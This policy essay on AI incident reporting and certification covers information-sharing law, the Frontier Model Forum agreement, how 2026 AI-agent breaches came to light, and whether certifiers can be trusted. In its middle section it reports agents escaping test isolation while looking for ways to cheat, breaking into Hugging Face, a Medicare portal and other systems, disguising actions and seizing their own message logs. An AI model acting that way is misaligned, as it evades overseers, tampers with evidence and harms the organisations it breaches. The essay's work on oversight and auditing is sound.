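The last column is misleading on its own. Sharing collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one private company joined and supplied more than 8 million. Over the same five years, the number of participants fell by almost two-thirds, though the legal protections stayed in force. The inspector general blamed inadequate recruitment. Of the 135 participants the inspector general approached for feedback, ten responded, all private, and they found the service useful. Companies also share indicators outside this service, so the figures do not cover all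 the sharing the act protects.

The act's future has been uncertain since its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until the end of January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. On 3 February, Congress renewed it again until 30 September and covered the earlier gap retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. By November 2026, the expiry date was 11 December.

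Thirty-five business groups tried to end this pattern by asking Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House's version of the bill included one. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wanted any long renewal to include a provision on free speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026). On 8 December the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the act once more (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January, which may make a longer renewal easier.

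Anything that companies share before the act expires stays protected afterwards. But a company deciding whether to join a sharing scheme needs to know whether next year's reports will be protected too. An AI law with a short expiry date would give it little reason to hire the staff and build the systems that sharing requires.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers have not waited for a law of their own. In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. The Forum had spent the previous year defining its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three categories:

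- vulnerabilities and other flaws, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as groups that try to steal or manipulate models, and the methods they use;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Incidents have no separate category, so a developer whose agent broke out of a test could share the flaw that let it out without mentioning that the agent then entered somebody's system. This probably makes lawyers more willing to approve sharing, much as companies find it easier to keep bug reports than incident reports. But the other members might not realise how serious the flaw was.

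The agreement also limits how members may use the information they receive. They can use it to detect threats, plan for incidents, test and monitor models, build safeguards, make training safer, do safety research, write internal safety policies and find flaws in their own systems. Each use must serve safety or security, so a member may not use a rival's report to make its own model more capable. The Forum has also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it does not describe them in detail.

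The Forum credits the agreement's first year with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, among other things. These claims are plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers and is considering how to share information with governments.

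Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the Forum has not published how many reports members shared, how quickly they shared them or what any of them changed as a result. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a member has ever misused a report. The full agreement is not public either, so they cannot know how the Forum enforces it, if at all, as a contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained. Much of this information would be of no use to an attacker or a plaintiff. The Forum could publish the agreement's enforcement terms and each member's participation without revealing any vulnerabilities.

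### What a certifier could publish

A certifier with access to the reports could publish whether each company takes part, how promptly it reports and whether it finishes its repairs.

| Subject | Possible public statement | What outsiders still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | The company contributed useful reports in every quarter of the year | How many reports, and what they were about |
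| Timeliness | It sent at least 90% of first notices within the scheme's deadline, and none more than 30 days late | When any particular incident happened |
| Repairs | It closed at least 80% of repairs by their due date and restricted the affected systems in the other cases | What was broken |

The statements use ranges because exact figures can reveal how many repairs there were. If a company had closed five of six repairs and the certifier published a rate of 83%, a reader could work out that there had been at least six, because no smaller number gives that percentage. A range such as "at least 80%" doesn't reveal the total, since it could mean one repair out of one or 45 out of 50.

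Totals for a small group have a similar weakness. Suppose six companies had nine serious incidents between them and the certifier published the total. A company that had eight of them would know that its five rivals had one between them. If five of the companies shared their numbers with each other, they could work out the sixth's. The certifier could publish a range instead of an exact total, or wait until the group had more members.

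The timing of a certificate update can also reveal which company had an incident. If the certifier lowered a company's repair rating a week after a well-known outage, readers would connect the two. The certifier could avoid this by updating every certificate on the same day each year, except for withdrawals, which customers need to hear about at once. Marking timeliness "not applicable" for companies with no incidents that year would reveal that all the others had at least one. The certifier could prevent this by including drill results in every company's figures, but this would hide good records as well as bad ones.

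The lessons should appear separately from the certificates, with names removed and after other developers have had enough time to fix the same flaw. Readers could then learn from an incident without knowing which certificate it related to.

Even a well-designed certificate of this kind would leave the public without a lot of information. A company with one trivial bug and a company whose agent had killed someone could publish identical statements if both reported promptly and finished their repairs. A hospital choosing between their products would want to know the difference. Researchers could not look for patterns that the certifier had missed, and lawmakers would have less evidence about which near misses companies should be legally required to report.

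Some of this loss could be temporary. The scheme could release full reports after a fixed period, perhaps once the deadline for most lawsuits had passed and the models involved were no longer in use. Companies would probably write more cautiously if they knew their reports would become public, so a certifier might try this first with reports of minor incidents.

The people harmed by an incident should be told about it even when the report is confidential. A patient who received dangerous advice, or a company whose systems an agent entered, needs to know in order to limit the damage. Aviation's reporting system and the 2015 act both leave other legal reporting duties in place, and an AI scheme should do the same. It should also make notifying victims a condition of the certificate, since the law may not require it.

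## Checking that reports are true and complete

When a certifier keeps reports secret, customers have only its word that a company reports honestly, so the certifier needs ways to find out. Reporting can fail in three ways:

- A false report contains something untrue. For example, a company might write that its engineers stopped an agent within an hour when they took a week.
- A selective report is accurate but incomplete. The company leaves out its worst incident, or describes an incident without mentioning the warnings it ignored.
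- An undetected incident never reaches a report because nobody at the company noticed it.

A penalty can discourage a company from lying in its reports or deliberately leaving things out. But a penalty for hiding incidents doesn't help uncover incidents the company hasn't noticed.

### How the 2026 breaches came to light

The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents entered or misused other organisations' systems, are a good test of which checks work.

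| Incident | Happened | Developer detected it | Developer told those affected | Became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, after warnings since late May | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
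| Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems | May | Probably late July | Unclear | About 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the news report, according to employees | Unclear | Early September | OpenAI employees, through Reuters |
| Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications | May and August | Unclear | By October | October | Anthropic |
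| Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another during a cybersecurity test. They bypassed both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

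A technical report that OpenAI published the same day describes the earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the same cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal server had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing two days later. The leaders of the response did not yet know about the agents' messages or did not grasp what they meant. So OpenAI's monitoring had worked to some extent, but the people who saw the signs did not pass them on to the people who could have acted. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response.

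The Medicare breach took much longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. An agent researching medical spending broke into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

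OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff did not see it until the next day. The government was slow too, as the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach at the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for how it had responded.

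Google's dates are less certain. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the break-ins happened in May, while Irregular, an outside security firm, was testing Gemini. The newspaper report came about four months later, so the delay of nearly two months that Fischer and Presta describe probably began when Google learned of the break-ins, which would have been in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) points out that by September Google was one of the few large developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

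These dates suggest that one disclosure led to others. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms, according to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI also discovered the Medicare breach after the Hugging Face attack. Sharing is supposed to prompt such discoveries, but the sequence also means that several incidents had gone unnoticed or unreported until another company's disclosure led developers to look.

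Mandatory reporting did little to reveal the recent incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, finds that the public learned of them from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government testers.

### Which checks catch which failures

| Check | False report | Selective report | Undetected incident |
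|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved logs | Strong, if nobody can alter them | Strong, if the assessor sees all of them | Useful for later searches |
| Sampling by auditors | Good | Good for frequent omissions, poor for a single one | Weak |
| Outside databases and victims' accounts | Good | Good | Good, if the victim noticed |
| Whistleblowers | Good | Strong | None |
| Independent investigation | Strong | Depends on the scope | Only by luck |

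Preserved logs let an assessor compare a company's account with records made at the time. They also let a company find an incident later, as OpenAI did when it searched its June runs in August and found the Medicare breach.

The company has to keep the logs where neither its managers nor its agents can change them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found reason for concern about agents when it examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small and obvious trials of the technique. Agents had also gained control of the system that stored their messages by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages as evidence. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the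 copy in any important way but could not rule it out.

An assessor cannot read every log, so it has to sample them. Suppose a company has 200 alerts in a year and has wrongly dismissed five real incidents. An assessor who examines 20 alerts at random has a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the company has wrongly dismissed only one incident, the chance falls to 10%, and the assessor would have to examine 100 alerts for a 50% chance of finding it.

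Random sampling is likely to expose a company that hides incidents routinely, but it can easily miss a single serious one. An assessor can reduce that risk by examining every alert that involves an outside system or an agent gaining new permissions, and sampling the rest. The sample should come from the raw alerts rather than the company's list of incidents, because a company would leave anything it was hiding off that list. This method still misses events that never triggered an alert.

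An assessor can compare a company's reports with public incident databases, lawsuits, complaints from victims and research. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies before it examined the Hugging Face attack. An assessor could ask each company which of those cases appear in its log.

Victims' records are particularly useful because the developer does not control them. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence, which helped to confirm that the two companies' cases were connected. The Australian documents show when OpenAI's email arrived and that OpenAI described the breach as a "security vulnerability", which may have made the email look like a routine tip about a software flaw. The email stated that an OpenAI model had got into the server, so it was not a false report,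 but an assessor might reasonably mark it down for clarity.

Some victims never notice an incident. Services Australia seems to have learned of the break-in from OpenAI. The Philadelphia police had the false tip from July, but apparently did not know that an AI model had sent it until Anthropic told them. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may be unable to see incidents at all. Matias and Zhang therefore recommend collecting reports from everyone involved in deploying a model, not only from its developer.

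**Whistleblowers.** Employees may know what the company has left out. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the denial, as Fortune reports it, does not directly address the allegation about executives. Outsiders cannot determine whether employees were pressured, but the employees were right that the incident had happened.

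Leaks also added to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but did not say when. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. The dates OpenAI published in August support their claim, since the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July and the decisive alert came on 19 July.

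A certifier could make it easier for employees to speak up without going to a newspaper. It could run a confidential hotline, choose which staff to interview, and refuse to certify a company whose contracts forbid employees from talking to it. The law only partly protects employees who speak up. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report certain dangers to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but not those who go to the press. The certifier would still need to check what it heard, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. Even if the hotline is confidential, managers of a small team may guess who called.

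### What METR could and could not see

Independent investigation is the most thorough check on a single incident, and METR's work at OpenAI is the best example in AI so far. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. From this they estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

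METR checked whether the records were complete by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the matches, it concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Since parts of many transcripts were missing, it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A certifier could use the same method on other records, for example by picking customer complaints at random and looking for each one in the incident log.

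On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the limits of that selection, OpenAI ran a broader search and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR had already seen. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it could have refused, so a certifier should have a contractual right to request more records.

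Other limits remained:

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' first message boards in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident or whether its planned repairs were adequate.
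- METR could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly.
- There was too much material for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to analyse it. The model made mistakes that METR sometimes took a while to notice.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, apart from omissions the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

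METR also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The two reports came out on the same day, and readers could easily have taken the independent report as confirmation of OpenAI's. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

The most serious limit was that METR had not agreed to look for other incidents. By its last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach, but Services Australia did not learn of it until more than three weeks after that visit. However well METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had no chance of finding that omission. A certifier can learn from an investigation of one incident whether the company described it truthfully, but not whether the company has disclosed its other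 incidents.

### When hiding does not pay

A certifier does not have to catch every omission, as long as companies expect to lose by hiding things. If p is the chance of discovery, F the penalty for hiding an incident and G what the company gains by hiding it, then hiding does not pay when

p × F ≥ G.

A company's gain from hiding an incident includes avoiding lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment. Suppose that gain is worth 10. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty must be at least 50 to deter hiding. If the only penalty is losing a certificate worth 20, the chance of discovery must be at least 50%.

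| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed when hiding gains 10 | Penalty needed when hiding gains 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 50 | 500 |
| 50% | 20 | 200 |

The condition assumes that a company keeps its gain even if someone later discovers the incident, which can happen if, for example, the company wins a large contract in the meantime. If discovery wipes out the gain, the condition is easier to meet, because the company gains only when it escapes discovery. With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty then has to be 40, and losing a certificate worth 20 is enough if the chance is one in three.

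Like a flat reward, the threat of losing a certificate does little to make companies disclose their worst incidents, because the loss is the same whatever they hide. If the certificate is worth 20, there is no other penalty, and the certifier has a 50% chance of discovering a hidden incident, companies could be deterred from hiding incidents that would cost them up to 10 to disclose, but not one that would cost 100. One remedy is to add the refundable bond that Kolt and colleagues proposed. If a company lost a deposit of 30 along with its certificate, the total penalty would be 50, and a 20% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it from hiding an incident that would cost 10 to disclose. For the gravest incidents, larger penalties would probably have to come from the law.

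The other remedy is to combine checks, which raises the chance of discovery. If three independent checks each have a 20% chance of finding a hidden incident, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. In practice the checks aren't fully independent, because a manager who deletes a log may defeat both the auditor and the investigator. Whistleblowers and victims add more than a second audit would, since they don't rely on the same records.

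Companies would gain more from hiding incidents if the certifier punished them for the incidents themselves, which is another reason to leave that punishment to regulators and courts. The certifier should also reduce the penalty for a company that corrects an omission before anyone asks about it. Otherwise, a company that has hidden something has a strong incentive to keep hiding it.

The same condition helps in judging how much credit a disclosure deserves. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of making the connection, but Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI and would probably have worked it out. OpenAI was far slower to disclose the Medicare breach, but nobody else seems to have noticed it in almost three months, so OpenAI could probably have kept quiet. Its late email is therefore arguably better evidence of candour than its prompt announcement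 about Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications deserves credit for the same reason.

### GovAI's recommendations and the risks of reporting too much or too soon

GovAI published its brief on 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack exposed gaps in the reporting laws. Californian officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European law did not require an outside investigation or require OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers. According to Fischer and Presta, the European Commission's AI Office later judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

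GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers and regulators:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
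6. Encourage candid, early reports by trying out safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

A certifier could adopt much of this without new laws. It could require preserved data, independent investigations and verified repairs for certification, and insist that developers include incidents from training and internal testing. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches both happened before any customer was using the model responsible. But only a legislature can create a broad safe harbour or extend the duty to developers that do not want a certificate.

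Making agents traceable may be the most valuable of these measures for finding undetected incidents. If Anthropic's agent had identified itself when it contacted the Philadelphia police, the police could have complained to Anthropic in July, and Anthropic would not have needed two months to discover the tip. But an agent that has escaped its controls may remove or avoid its label, so the developer should attach the label to the agent's network traffic at a point the agent cannot reach.

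The alert of 27 June partly supports the Frontier Model Forum's worry that a broad duty to report would bury serious incidents among trivial ones. OpenAI's responders did not think the alert serious enough to stop the test, so a regulator who received it among thousands of others might have missed it too. A narrower rule would have worked better. Without asking for every alert, a certifier could require a report whenever agents reach the internet despite a block, as they did in May, or take administrator control of an internal server, as they did in June.

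There is a similar case against hasty reporting. Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack greatly understated the number of agents, and METR had to revise its findings each time it received more data. A company that expects punishment for every early mistake will wait until it is certain. But waiting can leave others at risk. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited to finish its internal investigation before telling Services Australia, and later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. On 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach, Services Australia confirmed that the portal still had a security weakness, which others could have found and used in the meantime.

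Scoring the first notice separately from the full account reduces both risks, as long as the company marks the notice as provisional. The certifier should treat a prompt correction as a sign of good reporting, and penalize a false claim only if the company knew it was false or failed to correct it.

### What a certifier could have caught

A certifier would have been most likely to catch incidents that a company knew about but had not reported. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for 29 days before it emailed Services Australia. An annual visit on a random date would have had an 8% chance of falling within that period, but a monthly check of the internal log would almost certainly have found the breach. An annual assessor could still have discovered the delay afterwards from the dates in the log.

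More simply, the company could send the certifier a dated entry, without details, whenever it opens an incident file. A few days later, the certifier could ask whether the company had told those affected. The certifier should also require the company to get an acknowledgement from someone responsible for the affected system, because an email to a public inbox may go unread.

A confidential hotline might have revealed the German wiki incident, since several employees apparently knew of it and disagreed with keeping it quiet. In the Gemini case, the certifier could have compared Google's records with those of Irregular, which ran the test. The certifier would have needed a right to see contractors' records, and the comparison would have been unlikely to reveal the incident until Irregular or Google realised what had happened.

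The Hugging Face attack would have been harder to prevent. An assessor who happened to review the alert of 27 June might have questioned the decision to let the test continue, but the break-in came only two weeks later. A certifier could have done more by requiring OpenAI to decide in advance which events would stop a test and to report those events to someone senior. Then on-call staff would not have had to judge whether agents leaving one another messages was serious.

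The certifier would have been least able to find the incidents that nobody had noticed, such as the Medicare breach before August and the false police tip before late September, because it could not have searched billions of runs itself. Planted test events might have shown that the developers' monitoring was weak, but they would not have revealed any particular breach. A developer found some of these incidents by searching its own records after a public failure. A certifier could make this routine by requiring every certified developer to search its logs within a month after another developer discloses a serious incident, and to report how it searched even if it found nothing.

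## Whether the certifier can be trusted

All of these checks depend on the certifier wanting to find what a company is hiding, but certifiers often have reasons not to look very hard.

### How a certifier goes wrong

The most familiar reason to doubt a certifier is that the company it assesses usually chooses it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Suppose a certifier has ten clients that each pay $1 million a year, and it discovers that one is hiding an incident. If it refuses to renew the certificate, it loses $1 million a year. If it renews and the incident later becomes public, it loses that client and four others, or $5 million a year. On average, the certifier loses less by renewing if the chance of exposure is below 20%.

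*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and fewer when the same auditor had visited the factory before.

Competition among certifiers can make the problem worse, because clients may choose the certifier most likely to pass them. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The bills on independent verification organisations would create a similar market.

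An assessor can also depend on a company for access. METR could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access, and a company may not give access again to an assessor who publishes harsh findings.

Finally, the companies may run the certifier themselves. They know the technology best, but they can write criteria they already meet, and each has a reason to judge the others leniently. INPO, the nuclear operators' body, is backed by a federal regulator. The American chemical industry tried a similar arrangement with much weaker enforcement.

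### A chemical industry code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, started a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to join. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency planning. During the 1990s the programme had no compulsory outside audits and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

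In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Using a federal register, they compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected from a plant of the same size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join the self-regulation program. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to the rest of the industry.

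The plants reported their own emissions, and members differed from non-members in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully capture. Emissions were also only one of the programme's concerns. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied both emissions and accidents, using data up to 2001. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds.

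This may be because a company suffers much of the harm from its own accidents, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its pollution. Sharing an incident report is more like cutting pollution, because most of the benefit goes to others. A voluntary AI code might therefore lead developers to run safer tests without making them more open about the tests that went wrong.

### Privacy seals and adverse selection

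For an annual fee, TRUSTe let websites display a seal as evidence of good privacy practices. It relied heavily on each site's privacy policy and the operator's own account of what the site did.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared certified sites with about half a million other popular ones. It used test results from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software downloaded programs from each site to look for spyware and gave the site a new email address to see how much spam arrived. About 2.5% of the uncertified sites proved untrustworthy, compared with 5.4% of those certified by TRUSTe. A large gap remained when Edelman considered only complex commercial sites, which are the most likely to want certification.

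A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. This is adverse selection, because a seal helps a spammer much more than a well-known shop that customers already trust, and weak checks let both get one. BBBOnLine's competing seal had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that displayed it were somewhat more trustworthy than others.

Edelman's comparison is a snapshot from 2006, so it cannot show whether sites behaved worse after receiving the seal. It also tested for spam and spyware, which are not quite what TRUSTe was certifying, and nearly 95% of TRUSTe's sites passed. But TRUSTe's checks were weak. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews it claimed to carry out. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

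The AI company that most wants a certificate may be the one whose customers have started to doubt it, so the certifier should not take eagerness to apply as a sign of candour. Those doubts are not a reason to turn the company away, since it may also have the most to improve.

### A voluntary standard that went with better conduct

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has a better record. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,700 American facilities subject to federal air-pollution law. Certified facilities complied with the law better than uncertified ones, even after the study adjusted for differences that might have led a facility to seek the certificate. A companion article, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more.

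The "weak sword" in that title is an outside audit whose results the facility can keep private. This is mild enforcement, but Responsible Care lacked even that in the 1990s. Potoski and Prakash think the standard works because its good reputation rewards facilities for precautions they would not otherwise take.

The adjustment may not have removed all the differences between the two groups, so certification may explain only part of the result. The standard's success is still puzzling, because facilities choose and pay their own auditors. Government oversight may have helped. These facilities also faced legal limits and federal or state inspectors, so an auditor who overlooked a serious violation could not be sure it would stay hidden, whereas no such inspector checks for near misses at an AI company.

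### How Gujarat made its auditors honest

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required certain polluting plants to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial at 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Roughly half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

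- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

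Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly only under the new one. This suggests that their earlier misreporting came from their incentives rather than their skill or character. But the researchers tested the changes together, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from pay, assignment or re-checking.

The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, whereas an AI company that disliked its assigned assessor could leave a voluntary scheme. Nobody can measure candour as directly as an engineer can remeasure smoke from a chimney. But a second assessor could repeat parts of the work, such as classifying the same sample of alerts or planting new test events.

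### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. It describes four layers of controls and audits. The table summarises them from Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and its last column shows what a certificate for sharing would still need to settle.

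| Layer | What each company should have | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and measures to stop them hacking into systems | Which events count as incidents |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls and detection work and that the company fixes problems | When the team must tell anyone outside |
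| External auditor or evaluator | An independent assessment of whether the controls work | Who qualifies, who chooses them and what they may publish |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive the teams' and auditors' reports and oversee repairs | What other developers and the public may learn |

The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" these layers. Their only firmer statement was that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". That promise is also the part closest to information sharing, because none of the four layers requires a company to tell its competitors about an incident.

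According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to hire auditors by the end of the year. By the same date, each company is to form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they may have to begin work before a company has settled the standards to audit against.

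Supporters see the accord as a first step that the whole industry could accept. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it would give customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Trump praised the companies' self-policing and argued that outsiders would struggle to get into such complex models, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but sees open questions in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute.

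The accord does have some advantages. It took effect without action by Congress, which remains divided over AI legislation. It provides for outside auditors and independent directors, which puts it ahead of Responsible Care in its early years. The signatories also left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

Critics doubt that the companies will change their behaviour. Connor Martin used to negotiate national security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, where the law requires such agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applies the same tests to the accord and objects that nobody could show a company had broken a promise about what it "should" do. The accord also leaves commercial incentives unchanged. Martin argues that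 companies will move money and staff from capability to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability. Duball notes that Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, calls for legal liability and regulation instead.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, supports independent audits but points out that the accord does not define independence. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope that left out its main risks. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from the stricter rules Desai wants. The Gujarat trial still supports the concern, because the plants there also had outside auditors.

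### An industry-run standards body

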